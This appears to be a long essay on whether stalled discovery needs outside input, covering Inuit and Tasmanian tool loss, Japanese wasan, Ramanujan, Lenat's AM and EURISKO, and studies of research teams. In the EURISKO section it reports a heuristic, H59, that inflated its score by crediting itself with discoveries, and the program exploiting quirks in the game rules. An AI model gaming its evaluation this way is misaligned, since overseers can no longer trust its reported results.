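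*The Cultural Niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, who lost many of their older and more knowledgeable members to an epidemic in the 1820s. The survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows or fishing spears until Inuit from around Baffin Island reached them in the 1860s and taught them again. The Polar Inuit badly needed these tools but did not reinvent them in about forty years, which is good evidence that the visitors at least shortened the wait. The case is weaker evidence on whether new inventions need outsiders, because the survivors' own grandparents had known how to make these tools.

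### The dispute over Tasmania

The Tasmanian record is in dispute. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that bone points are the only artifact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Making one meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface, which was easier than weaving the baskets or building the seaworthy bark canoes that Tasmanians made afterwards. Henrich had described their boats as crude canoe-rafts of limited use. If bone points were as easy to make as Vaesen and colleagues say, Henrich's model cannot explain their loss, because it predicts that hard skills disappear first.

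A harsh climate is not a convincing alternative explanation. Henrich compared Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, a colder place where people hunted many of the same kinds of animals. The Fuegians made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process that used seven tools. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of population size from the effect of contact.

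Vaesen and colleagues also object that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, not from the best expert. In simulations where everyone copies a parent or the most common behavior, the link between population size and skill disappears. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the 2004 paper had already allowed for learning from parents. If a share *p* of learners copy the best person and the rest copy their parents, the whole equation is multiplied by *p*, so skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same. They also cite field studies in which children learn first from their parents and later from more skilled adults.

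This answer depends on the assumption that copying a parent loses no skill on average, since the change in skill is exactly zero when *p* is zero. If copying a parent were as error-prone as copying an expert, each additional learner who relied on a parent would raise the threshold.

The best direct evidence for the model's copying process comes from Tonga, where the anthropologist Adrian Bell studied women learning an unfamiliar weaving technique. According to Henrich and colleagues, the women's skills followed the Gumbel distribution, and Bell's estimates of α and β made a loss of skill plausible if the teachers were not skilled enough. Tongans had lost this technique once before, after Europeans arrived, so contact with outsiders doesn't always protect knowledge. Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper. In *Reply to Henrich et al*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues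 (2016) responded that they had never denied that population size plays a role in cultural evolution, and objected only to using it to explain the archaeological record.

### Tests on other societies

Islands offer a better test than a single case because there are many and the sea limits contact between them. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing and shellfish-gathering tools in ten Pacific societies around the time of early European contact.

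| Society | Population | Contact with others | Kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | low | 13 |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | low | 22 |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | low | 24 |
| Yap | 4,791 | high | 43 |
| Lau (Fiji) | 7,400 | high | 33 |
| Trobriand Islands | 8,000 | high | 19 |
| Chuuk | 9,200 | high | 40 |
| Manus | 13,000 | low | 28 |
| Tonga | 17,500 | high | 55 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | low | 71 |

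Larger populations had more kinds of tools, and their tools tended to have more parts. In Kline and Boyd's count, a stick for prying clams off a reef had one part and a baited crab trap had 16, according to the science writer Matt Ridley. Hawaii had the most tools despite little contact with other societies, which fits a model where contact matters only because it adds people. Yap had far more tools than Santa Cruz, which was nearly as populous but more isolated, so contact may also help smaller societies. But the Trobriand Islands had plenty of contact and few tools. With only ten societies, one or two unusual ones could change the result.

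Evidence from other kinds of society is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found the same relationship among 40 groups of farmers and herders. Surveys cited in *Expanding the causal menu* found that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of failing to find food predicts tools better than population does. In *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, the anthropologist Dwight Read points to two Inuit groups in Greenland that had complex equipment although each had only a few hundred people to learn from. With 300 learners, Henrich's equation allows only skills with an α/β below about 6.3, so these groups should have had simpler tools than the Tasmanians. But one of the two groups was the Polar Inuit, whose losses after the epidemic also support Henrich. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*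 (Read and Andersson, 2020) adds that Henrich's model works only if the best people are implausibly skilled.

Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, and only two supported population size. Henrich and colleagues dispute the count. They say that several of the negative studies share nearly the same data, that one contains no test, and that the list omits eight relevant studies. Their main objection is that researchers used census populations when the theory concerns everyone who shares information, which may include many neighboring groups. The objection is fair, but it creates the same problem as Kroeber's patterns. Unless someone measures the pool of learners in advance, a defender of the theory can explain any complex toolkit in a small group by supposing that the pool was larger than it looked.

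Experiments haven't settled the matter either. Several found that larger groups develop better skills, but in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, paper planes improved over the generations when people saw one earlier plane, but not when they saw two or four. *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion*, a recent model of how modern humans spread, still assumes the population hypothesis without testing it.

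Contact can also bring a society inventions made elsewhere, which a larger population alone cannot do. In the model in *Greater than the sum of its parts*, separate populations make different inventions, and migrants combine these into new ones. An isolated society would have to make both of the original inventions itself.

### Japanese mathematics under the Tokugawa shoguns

Japan had about 30 million people in the eighteenth century, far more than any threshold in Henrich's model, and its rulers restricted contact with the outside world for over two hundred years. In the 1630s the Tokugawa shogunate banned Japanese people from traveling abroad and expelled the Portuguese. The mathematics that developed over the next two centuries is called *wasan*. It drew heavily on Chinese mathematics at the start, including the abacus and a thirteenth-century method for solving equations with counting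 rods. From 1641, authors kept the field supplied with problems by ending their books with unsolved ones for readers, who published solutions along with new problems of their own.

Seki Takakazu made his name by solving a set of these. He extended the Chinese method to equations with several unknowns, and in 1683 he described determinants, which are numbers calculated from an array of coefficients and used to help eliminate unknowns. Leibniz described them in a letter ten years later. Seki's work on what Europeans call the Bernoulli numbers appeared in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli's in 1713, both after their authors' deaths. In 1722 Seki's student Takebe Katahiro found an infinite series for the square of the arcsine, about fifteen years before Leonhard Euler. An 1822 tablet at a Japanese shrine presented a result about a ring of six touching spheres, and the English chemist Frederick Soddy published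 the same result in 1937.

Other results came later than in Europe. Matsunaga Yoshisuke gave a series for the arcsine in 1739, about seventy years after Newton. *Wasan* mathematicians calculated many areas and volumes with such series, and by the nineteenth century they had extensive tables of integrals. But they never found the general theorem that finding areas and finding slopes are inverse operations, which made European calculus so powerful. They also emphasized proof less and did not develop their methods alongside a theory of motion, as Newton did. Their problems came mostly from geometry and from one another, so they had little reason to ask what force makes a planet move in an ellipse.

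*Wasan* therefore kept advancing, at least by its own standards, which counts against the idea that an isolated tradition soon runs out of discoveries. Its omissions fit the view that a community working on its own problems can miss a whole framework, but they are weak evidence that outside input was necessary. Most European mathematicians also missed calculus until two of them found it, and no one knows whether *wasan* would have found it too after another few centuries of isolation. In 1872 the new Meiji government ordered schools to teach Western mathematics, and *wasan* soon faded.

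The isolation was also incomplete. Dutch and Chinese merchants traded at Nagasaki throughout, and in 1720 the shogun relaxed a ban on Chinese books that contained European learning. Within about a decade, Japanese scholars had translated a Chinese work that included trigonometry. In *A History of Japanese Mathematics* (1914), David Eugene Smith and Yoshio Mikami considered whether European work on infinite series had reached Japan through Jesuits in China. If it had, some of the later Japanese results would not be independent discoveries.

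### Ramanujan before 1913

Srinivasa Ramanujan, who grew up in Kumbakonam in southern India, is the best-known case of a mathematician working alone. As a schoolboy he got hold of George Carr's *Synopsis of Elementary Results in Pure Mathematics*, a book from the 1880s that listed about 5,000 results, mostly with little or no proof. He worked through it, then filled notebooks with thousands of his own results. In January 1913 he sent about 120 of them to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy. Hardy recognized some and managed to prove others, but a few formulas for continued fractions were unlike anything he had seen. He decided they must be true because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them.

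Hardy later estimated that about two-thirds of Ramanujan's best work in India was rediscovery, though Bruce Berndt, who spent decades editing and proving the entries in Ramanujan's notebooks, thought this too high. The rediscoveries included two identities about infinite series that Leonard Rogers had published in 1894, now called the Rogers–Ramanujan identities. Even on Hardy's estimate, a third of the work was new, a remarkable share for someone with an outdated textbook. Isolation slowed Ramanujan but did not stop him from reaching the results he rediscovered, which a good library would have saved him years of work on.

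Ramanujan made a more serious mistake about prime numbers. He claimed in letters to Hardy that he had a nearly exact formula for how many primes there are below a given number. The formula gives excellent approximations, so checking it against known counts would have encouraged him, but its errors eventually grow much larger than he believed. Hardy explained that Ramanujan knew almost nothing about functions of complex numbers. He had in effect reasoned as if the zeta function, which governs how primes are distributed, had no complex zeros, when it has infinitely many. More calculation by hand would not have exposed the error. He needed a better evaluator, in this case the theory of complex functions and someone who demanded proofs.

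Ramanujan was never entirely isolated, even before Hardy answered his letter. He had attended college and used its library, knew several Indian mathematicians, and in 1911 published a paper on Bernoulli numbers in the journal of the Indian Mathematical Society. He wrote to Hardy after reading a short book in which Hardy stated that nobody had found a sufficiently exact expression for the number of primes below a given number.

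After Ramanujan moved to Cambridge in 1914, he and Hardy worked on partitions, the ways of writing a whole number as a sum of whole numbers. The number 4 has five: 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1. Their formula, published in 1918, gave the number of partitions of 200 to within 0.004 of the correct value, 3,972,999,029,388. Ramanujan had insisted that such an accurate formula must exist, and Hardy supplied the complex analysis to derive it. European mathematicians had needed most of the nineteenth century to develop that theory. Ramanujan might have worked it out himself with enough time, but he died in 1920 at the age of 32.

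## 1976 to 1984: AM and EURISKO, two discovery programs that stalled

AM, a program Douglas Lenat wrote as a doctoral student at Stanford University, started from 115 simple concepts such as set, equality and union, where Ramanujan had started from Carr's book. Lenat gave it no numbers and no way to prove anything, but in a run of about two hours it defined numbers, multiplication and primes, and proposed that every number splits into primes in only one way. After that, most of what it produced was useless. Lenat spent the next several years trying to overcome this with a second program, EURISKO, which the discussion forum LessWrong counts among the first recursively self-improving systems.

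### From sets to primes

Lenat (1976), in *AM*, describes each concept as a record with about 25 slots for its definition, examples, generalizations, estimated worth and so on. The definition was a short program in the language Lisp that tested whether something was an example of the concept. Lenat, in *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on the second program, shows how AM could alter such a definition. The test for a set of sets was, in words:

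*s* is a Set, and every member of *s* is a Set.

To make this more general, AM could replace Set with List:

*s* is a List, and every member of *s* is a List.

A list, unlike a set, may contain the same item twice. AM needed no knowledge of lists of lists to make this change. It swapped one word, treated the new program as the definition of some related concept, and later searched for examples to test whether the concept was worth keeping.

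AM generated tasks using about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was to generalize a concept if AM found very few examples of it, and another was to study the inverse of any interesting function. AM put the tasks on a list called the agenda, with the reasons for each, and always worked on the task with the strongest reasons.

AM started with sets and reached primes in several steps. It found few examples of equal sets, so it weakened equality to "has the same length as". According to *Discovery Systems* (1987) by Haase, who later rebuilt part of the program at MIT, a heuristic called Canonize then looked for a standard form that all collections of the same length would share. It replaced every item with the letter T, so that (a, b, c) and (x, y, z) both became (T, T, T). Lenat named these rows of T's "Numbers". Joining two rows gave addition, and repeated addition gave multiplication.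 The inverse of multiplication gave all the ways to write a number as a product, and from these AM got each number's divisors. It then grouped numbers by how many divisors they have. Only the number 1 has exactly one divisor, so AM lowered the worth of that group. Many numbers have exactly two, so it raised the worth of that group, the primes.

By the end of its run, AM had about 300 concepts. Lenat estimated that 25 of the new ones were winners, 100 acceptable and 60 losers. AM also singled out numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12. Lenat thought studying these numbers was a waste of time until he began to work on them himself, and he later learned that Ramanujan had defined them in 1915.

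### Two explanations of why AM stopped

After about 200 discoveries, AM began defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. The share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, according to Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), which is based partly on an interview with Lenat. AM also got into loops. It once composed the operation Compose with itself, then composed the result with itself, and so on.

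AM's work was getting worse even before its runs ended for lack of computer memory, and Lenat blamed missing knowledge more than a shortage of time or memory. AM could invent concepts but not heuristics, and the rules he had written with sets in mind worked poorly for numbers. Lenat (1979), in *AM article for AI Handbook*, called this the "ultimate impediment" to AM's progress.

Lenat tested this explanation by adding some heuristics for the new fields, and the share of good concepts rose only slightly. This suggests that missing heuristics were not the whole explanation, although Johnson does not report how many Lenat added or how good they were. Adding concepts had a larger effect. Lenat spent about a day giving AM a couple of dozen ideas from plane geometry, and AM was almost as productive with them as it had been with sets, defining parallel lines and similar triangles. This outside input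 gave AM more to discover in geometry but took it no further in number theory.

By 1983 Lenat had a different explanation. He wrote that AM had really been searching among short Lisp programs, not mathematical concepts. Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that a small change to a short Lisp program often produces another meaningful piece of mathematics. But as AM built on its own results, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to a program that long seldom produce anything useful.

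Random search finds short definitions far more easily than long ones. Suppose a language has ten symbols and a useful definition takes six of them. A program that strings six symbols together at random will produce that definition about once in a million tries. If a four-symbol phrase in the definition gets its own name, the language grows to 11 symbols but the definition shrinks to three, and random guessing produces it about once in 1,331 tries. The new name changes the representation without adding any facts, as a person does when they suddenly see a puzzle differently.

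If this explanation is right, AM stopped because it had no way to invent a more compact language for describing what it had already found. It didn't need more information about the world, because it could calculate everything it needed about whole numbers. A program that could invent such a language might have continued without help.

### Heuristics that change heuristics

EURISKO, which Lenat began to plan in 1976, represented each heuristic in the same way as any other concept, so one heuristic could modify another. One heuristic was to generalize any operation that had often succeeded. EURISKO applied this to a heuristic called H12 by changing an AND to an OR in the test for when H12 might be relevant. The new version passed the test more often but was actually relevant no more often. EURISKO deleted it, tried several rules that would have prevented the mistake, and kept one that prohibited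 that kind of change to a heuristic's conditions.

Early changes to the heuristics almost always made them worse. Each heuristic had one slot for its conditions and one for its actions, and either could hold more than a page of Lisp. Over about six years, Lenat divided the two slots into many specialized ones, such as a slot for what to print last. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and modified heuristics began to work. The change of representation that allowed this progress came from a person, but EURISKO then learned to make similar changes itself, adding about one slot for every seven heuristics it found.

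Something similar happened when Lenat used EURISKO to design computer circuits. It started from details such as electric fields and types of semiconductor, and quickly reinvented well-known devices, including a common kind of transistor. James Gibbons, an electrical engineer at Stanford, thought it was working at too low a level, so the team switched to describing the paths that current can take. After they also replaced systematic search with heuristics, EURISKO soon found a simple new device that performed two logical operations at once. Because the team made both changes, it is unclear how much Gibbons's advice contributed.

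### Waiting for the next burst

AM tended to abandon a theory when it stopped producing results and return to it when another theory stalled. Lenat thought this was a mistake. He observed that a developing field often appears to stagnate until a burst of discovery, often a lucky one, opens up new work. A researcher who leaves whenever progress levels off will make only superficial discoveries in many fields. He therefore gave EURISKO a separate agenda for each topic, and it could work on one topic for up to several days of computing time.

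Lenat did not measure this, but his observation raises the possibility that AM was in a lull and would have recovered. A typical run of AM used only about an hour of computing time, while EURISKO ran for about 500 hours on the same kind of mathematics.

| | AM | EURISKO |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | about 1 hour | about 500 hours |
| New concepts | about 185 | about 1,000 considered |
| New concepts judged acceptable or interesting | about 125 | 200 |
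| New heuristics judged valuable | none | 11 |

The comparison is rough, because the two programs ran on different machines and Lenat did not apply one fixed standard to their results. Still, far more computing time brought only a modest increase in good concepts. One of the 11 new heuristics was that if you need the inverse of a function even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to calculate it. This is sensible advice, but it applies to many subjects. Lenat had hoped for powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, and none of the 11 met both criteria.

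He suggested that either mathematicians had explored elementary mathematics so thoroughly that little was left for simple methods to find, or he had organized EURISKO's mathematical knowledge in too rigid and traditional a way. If the first explanation is right, even a better-organized program of this kind would have stalled, so the run is not enough to determine which one is right.

### The Traveller contest

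EURISKO did much better in Traveller, a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Players choose about 50 characteristics for each ship, and a fleet can have up to 100 ships. Lenat had never played, but he entered 146 concepts describing the game and a starting fleet of 20 large ships. The game's designers had calculated that a fleet like this was the best possible, and most of the human players brought something similar.

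EURISKO altered its fleets, simulated battles between them and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. If fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, it treated the cycle as a local peak and tried a very different design. Lenat had programmed this response, so EURISKO could leave some local peaks without outside input.

The result was a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. In a typical opening exchange it lost about 15 ships and sank five, but its opponent had only about 20. EURISKO's fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organizers then changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with mostly fast, unarmored ships. Some of EURISKO's own old rules still worked, including one for setting each characteristic close to its extreme but not at it.

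EURISKO used 1,300 hours of computing time on Traveller. Every 12 hours or so, Lenat read the results, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. At that rate he would have stepped in about a hundred times. He divided the credit for the win 60/40 in his own favor and wrote that neither he nor the program could have won alone.

Lenat's description of his work suggests that some of his help shortened EURISKO's search but was not necessary. He wrote that some of the errors he removed "would have wasted inordinate amounts of time before being corrected by EURISKO", which implies that the program would eventually have corrected them itself. He also recognized the value of some designs when the program had not, and this help may have been necessary. He reported no run in which EURISKO worked unaided for the same number of hours, so readers cannot check either his percentages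 or his claim that the program needed him.

### Two faults in EURISKO's tests

EURISKO scored the worth of every heuristic, up to 1,000, based partly on the discoveries it had helped to make. One new heuristic, H59, soon reached 999. Lenat examined what it did and found that whenever EURISKO made a conjecture with a high score, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. More computing time would not have revealed this, because H59 was excellent by EURISKO's own measure. Lenat then put some of the code where EURISKO could not change it. Language models that judge their own work can have a similar problem.

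The simulated battles were harder to cheat. A fleet could not win by claiming credit for another fleet's victory, and the simulator followed the same rules as the tournament. But EURISKO could exploit any quirk in those rules. In Traveller, a hit on a ship's crew reduces the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people become 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat admitted that most of what it had learned was about loopholes in the game and would not help a real navy.

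He saw the same limit in science. He wrote that a program that experiments in a simulator cannot get beyond the knowledge that went into the simulator. With a Newtonian simulator, it might find Newton's laws of motion, or Lagrange's, which describe the same motions in terms of energy, but not Einstein's. For example, the long axis of Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein's theory accounts for the difference. That difference would never appear in a Newtonian simulator, however many times the program ran the experiment.

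A program could still write down Einstein's equations, perhaps because they are mathematically attractive, but the simulator would mark them wrong wherever they disagreed with Newton's. The simulator would be wrong in the same way as the faulty evaluator in the nine-position example, and the program would need an observation of a real planet to correct it. This is stronger evidence that outside input is necessary than anything in AM's history, because we can say exactly what the simulator leaves out. But it applies only where the world can differ from the simulator, which rules out Traveller and arithmetic, where the rules settle every question.

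### How much of AM's work was Lenat's

*AM* (Ritchie and Hanna, 1984) used the program AM as an example of a wider problem in artificial intelligence. Ritchie and Hanna argued that researchers were building impressive programs without clearly stating the ideas behind them, which made it hard for others to build on the work. AM's performance was impressive, but its techniques were obscure.

Lenat's own thesis gives grounds for this complaint. In it he claims that all the results came from "totally unguided runs", and that the user gave AM no help during its best run. But his list of the tasks in that run shows that the user supplied methods for finding square roots, listing the ways to write a number as a product, and finding divisors. AM already had a slow method for each, so this help mainly saved time. But AM's memory and time were so limited that saving time may have determined how far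 it got.

The heuristics are a harder question. Lenat called them "compiled hindsight", and *The Nature of Heuristics* later extended the description to heuristics in general. He had learned mathematics before he wrote them, and he admitted that he might have unknowingly built in a path to known results. AM started with these heuristics, so if they did encode such a path, AM may have stopped when it reached the end of it. AM's success in geometry counts somewhat against this, since many of the same general heuristics were useful there too.

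Lenat and Brown's reply to Ritchie and Hanna, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, was printed directly after the critique in the same journal. In it, they set out the explanation based on Lisp and asked where the meaning of AM's discoveries lies. The explanation partly answers the critics, because it identifies what made AM work, but it also makes AM less impressive, since much of its success came from a fortunate choice of programming language. The reply was not entirely a response to the critique, as Lenat and Brown had published an earlier version at a conference in 1983. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich later called AM a success but a "methodological failure", because nobody had done the follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and why it failed.

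After rebuilding parts of AM and EURISKO, Haase concluded that a discovery program keeps going only if it can use its new concepts to make further ones. Suppose a program can combine any two of 115 concepts in one way, which gives at most 13,225 new concepts. If the program cannot combine the new concepts, it must eventually stop. If it can combine them, the next round starts with 13,340 concepts and almost 178 million possible combinations, and the program needs good heuristics to choose among them.

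Canonize, the heuristic that took AM from sets to numbers, did not meet this requirement. It could recognize only a few simple relationships between lists, and the rows of T's it produced had no structure for it to work on. AM used it only once. Haase also argued that a row of three T's is only one example of a collection with three members, and that Lenat supplied the general idea of "three" when he called the rows "Numbers". Haase designed his own program, CYRANO, to define the whole class of three-member collections, which it could then group into larger classes. In 1987 he expected this to work but could not yet report that it had.

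For decades other researchers could not check Lenat's programs, because he had kept EURISKO's code largely to himself and said he no longer had a copy. In November 2023, a few months after his death, a programmer searched for filenames mentioned in Lenat's thesis and found the code for both programs in an archive of Stanford's old computer files. White_Flame explains in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the files were password-protected until Lenat died. Another user got EURISKO running with almost no changes, and seveno4 explains how to do the same on a modern computer in *EURISKO*.

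The recovered code shows that EURISKO was a real, working program, but not yet how much it could do alone. Neither White_Flame nor seveno4 reports repeating the mathematics run or the search for a Traveller fleet. In *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, white-flame warns that one of AM's main files is much newer than the others, so the set may not match the version in the thesis. If the Traveller files are complete enough, someone could now measure the split that Lenat estimated at 60/40 by running two copies of EURISKO from the same start, with a person deleting bad heuristics from one of them twice a day.

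## From 1982: research teams and creative groups

Members of a research team bring different knowledge and can criticize one another all day, while EURISKO had one outside critic, who looked in about twice a day. Even so, Katz (1980), in *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Communication and Project Performance*, found that research groups tended to perform worse if their members had worked together for five years or more. The study, published in *Administrative Science Quarterly* in 1982, covered 50 project groups at the research laboratory of a large American corporation. The groups had 3 to 15 members and mostly worked on long-term problems, such as how to form fibers.

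Katz defined a group's age as the average time its members had worked on the project, so an old project could have a young group. On one randomly chosen day a week for 15 weeks, the laboratory's 345 engineers and scientists listed everyone they had talked to about work. Seven department managers and two laboratory directors rated the groups they knew well on a seven-point scale, without knowing the purpose of the study. *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (Katz and Allen, 1980) gives the average ratings, with ten groups in each row.

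| Average time on the project | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Under 1.5 years | 4.29 |
| 1.5 to 2.4 years | 4.89 |
| 2.5 to 3.4 years | 4.87 |
| 3.5 to 4.9 years | 4.82 |
| 5 years or more | 4.07 |

None of the ten oldest groups performed better than average. Three earlier studies had also found a rise and fall, with peaks between 16 months and about four years.

Katz and Allen fitted a curve to the ratings, where *X* is the group's age in years:

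performance = 4.89 × *X*^0.27 × e^(−0.10*X*).

The term *X*^0.27 rises quickly and then more slowly, which Katz and Allen interpreted as people learning to work together. The last term shrinks by about 10% a year. The product of the two terms peaks at 0.27/0.10, or 2.7 years. The curve accounts for over 80% of the variation in the data, but only because Katz and Allen first replaced the ratings with moving averages, which removes most of the scatter. The curve also can't show what causes the decline.

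### How much reduced contact explains

Engineers use the phrase "not invented here" for a team's belief that outsiders have nothing to teach it. Katz suspected that old groups develop this attitude and stop hearing new ideas and criticism. The oldest groups talked less with professionals outside the company, with other divisions such as marketing and manufacturing, and among themselves. Long-serving engineers in younger groups talked roughly as much as their newer colleagues, so the reduced communication was linked to the age of the group rather than to an engineer's length of service.

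To test whether less contact explained the lower ratings, Katz and Allen looked at groups with an average age of at least 2.5 years. Among 12 groups developing new products, the correlation between age and performance was −0.39. It weakened to −0.20 when they allowed for how much each group talked with other divisions, but not when they allowed for contact with outside professionals. Among 12 groups that improved existing products, the correlation weakened from −0.44 to −0.20 when they allowed for talk within the group, which isn't outside input. Outside professionals should matter most to research groups, but only six of them were old enough, too few for this analysis.

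These numbers are very uncertain. With 12 groups, a correlation of −0.39 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.79 to +0.24. Katz reported that a group's age had no significant effect once he accounted for communication, but a study this small could easily miss a real effect. Among all 17 groups that improved existing products, communication alone explained 14% of the variation in performance, while communication and age together explained 31%. Reduced contact may therefore explain only part of the decline.

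Katz considered whether old groups simply had weaker people. Over the next five years, their members became managers at about the same rate as members of middle-aged groups, and 19% were promoted for technical work, compared with 12% in the middle-aged groups. This is good evidence that the old groups did not have weaker people, but their projects could still have been harder. If successful projects finish and release their people, the groups still together after five years will tend to be the ones with the hardest problems.

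An old group may also be working with a technology that has little room left for improvement. Katz asked members how fast the skills they needed were changing, and old groups answered much as the others did. Their technology could still be aging, because a field can keep requiring new skills while one approach within it stops producing improvements. Katz also could not account for how far along each project was.

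Poor performance might also have reduced contact, since other divisions have less reason to call an unproductive team. Katz thought contact and performance probably affected each other. He also compared different groups at one time, so he never observed a group's performance rise and then decline. In *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Member Responses to Their Work* (1983), Katz noted that researchers had not yet learned how some stable groups keep performing well.

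### Replacing members

If old groups stall because they lack new ideas, new members should help. Katz and Allen initially reported that groups with a moderate mix of long-serving and recent members did best. Katz later found no clear relationship between this mix and performance after adjusting for the fact that older groups have more varied lengths of service.

Experiments give better evidence because researchers can choose at random who moves. In *Old wine in a new bottle*, Choi and Thompson (2005) moved some people between groups during a series of creative tasks and kept other groups intact. The groups with new members had more ideas and more kinds of ideas. In a second experiment, the most helpful newcomers were people who had been productive on an earlier task, and they also made the original members more creative. The newcomers replaced existing members, so extra labor cannot explain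 the result. Choi and Thompson cautioned that changing a real team can cause conflict, according to *The Psychologist*.

Comfort seems to be a poor guide to whether a group needs new people. *Mixing your teams up is key to group creativity* (Jarrett, 2007) describes an experiment by Charlan Nemeth and Margaret Ormiston. People found stable groups friendlier and more comfortable, but groups whose membership had changed were more creative.

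Newcomers can hurt a group when its task depends on members predicting what the others will do. McCarter and Sheremeta (2013), in *You Can't Put Old Wine in New Bottles*, had groups of four play a game that rewarded coordination, then replaced two of the players. Trust and performance both fell after the newcomers arrived. A research team needs both new ideas and coordination, so these experiments don't show how often a manager should change its members. The creative groups had also worked together only briefly and had not necessarily run out of ideas, so their results don't show that a newcomer can end a plateau.

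### Broadway musicals and scientific journals

Uzzi and Spiro (2005), in *Collaboration and Creativity*, traced the 2,092 composers, lyricists, directors and other artists behind 474 new Broadway musicals from 1945 to 1989. For each year they calculated *Q*, which is high when teams are closely connected by people who have worked together before or share past collaborators.

*Q* compares the real network with a random one made of teams of the same sizes. In 1947, two artists with a collaborator in common had a 31% chance of having also worked with each other, compared with 7% in the random network, a ratio of about 4.2. The average path from one artist to another through shared collaborators was 3.12 steps, compared with 2.27 in the random network, a ratio of 1.37. Dividing 4.2 by 1.37 gives a *Q* of about 3.

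Success followed an inverted U. A musical was about 2.5 times as likely to make a profit when *Q* was 2.6 as when it was 1.4, but its chances fell again at higher values. Uzzi and Spiro argued that ideas don't spread when teams have few links, and that too many links among the same people make everyone's ideas alike.

The evidence for the fall is much weaker than the evidence for the rise. *Q* was above 2.6 only from 1945 to 1949, when 70 new musicals opened, so anything else unusual about those years could have caused the fall. Uzzi and Spiro also checked the years 1919 to 1930, when *Q* averaged 4.8, and found that about 90% of new shows flopped, compared with about 75% when *Q* was near its best value. This supports their argument, but they had much less information about the earlier shows and could not control for other differences. They also did not find that individual teams go stale,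 since the share of repeated partnerships within a team had no detectable effect on its show's profits or reviews.

Teams can get new combinations from experienced people as well as from newcomers. *Team Assembly Mechanisms Determine Collaboration Network Structure and Team Performance* (Guimerà, Uzzi and colleagues, 2005) examined the teams behind papers in 32 scientific journals. In economics, ecology and social psychology, the journals with more citations per paper had more authors who had published in them before, but those authors were less likely to repeat earlier partnerships. In the most-cited social psychology journal, experienced authors filled an estimated 56% of places on teams, compared with 26% in the least-cited one. On these figures, the best mix is experienced people who have not worked together before. However, prestigious journals may attract established scientists, and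 a journal's citations are weak evidence about any one team.

### Surprising results and analogies

A laboratory also receives outside input from its own experiments. In the early 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year with four molecular biology laboratories and recorded their meetings. More than half of the results he analyzed were unexpected. The scientists usually blamed their methods first, and began to change their theories when the unexpected results kept appearing. Colleagues helped by questioning a researcher's explanation and suggesting others. A surprising result can therefore have no effect until someone challenges the researcher who wants to dismiss it.

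Only two of the 99 analogies Dunbar heard in 16 meetings came from outside biology, although many stories of discovery involve an analogy from a remote field. Most of the 99 compared the problem with something in the same organism or a related one. The scientists often forgot these analogies afterwards, so a historian who relied on their memories would miss much of the help they gave one another.

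Dunbar described two of the laboratories facing the same problem, a protein that stuck to a filter. One had members from varied backgrounds, who found a solution by analogy in one meeting. The members of the other all specialized in the bacterium *E. coli* and spent weeks trying one fix after another. Both groups solved the problem, so the wider knowledge saved time but wasn't necessary. With only one laboratory of each kind, the difference in speed may have had another cause.

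### Problems posted to outsiders

Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani (2010), in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 unsolved scientific problems that companies posted on a website called InnoCentive, with a cash prize for a solution. More than 12,000 scientists took part, and they solved about 30% of the problems. People whose field was further from the problem were more likely to win.

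The contest is some of the best evidence that outsiders can restart stalled work, because the companies' own researchers had already failed to solve the problems. But the website listed only these unsolved problems. The companies had already solved the ones that suited their own specialists, so the contest doesn't show that outsiders are better than specialists in general.

The number of people involved may explain much of the success. If 200 outsiders each have a 0.2% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.998^200, or 33%. In an earlier analysis of these contests by Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, nearly three-quarters of the winners said their solution drew at least partly on one that already existed. Like Ramanujan before he reached Cambridge, the companies lacked knowledge that someone else had. Nobody had the companies' researchers keep working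 on the problems for comparison, so we don't know how many of the solutions they would eventually have found themselves.

### Why groups have fewer ideas than the same people alone

Four people usually come up with many more ideas working separately than together, even after a researcher pools their separate ideas and removes the duplicates. Experiments found this soon after Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularized brainstorming in the 1950s, claimed that people think of about twice as many ideas in a group as they do alone.

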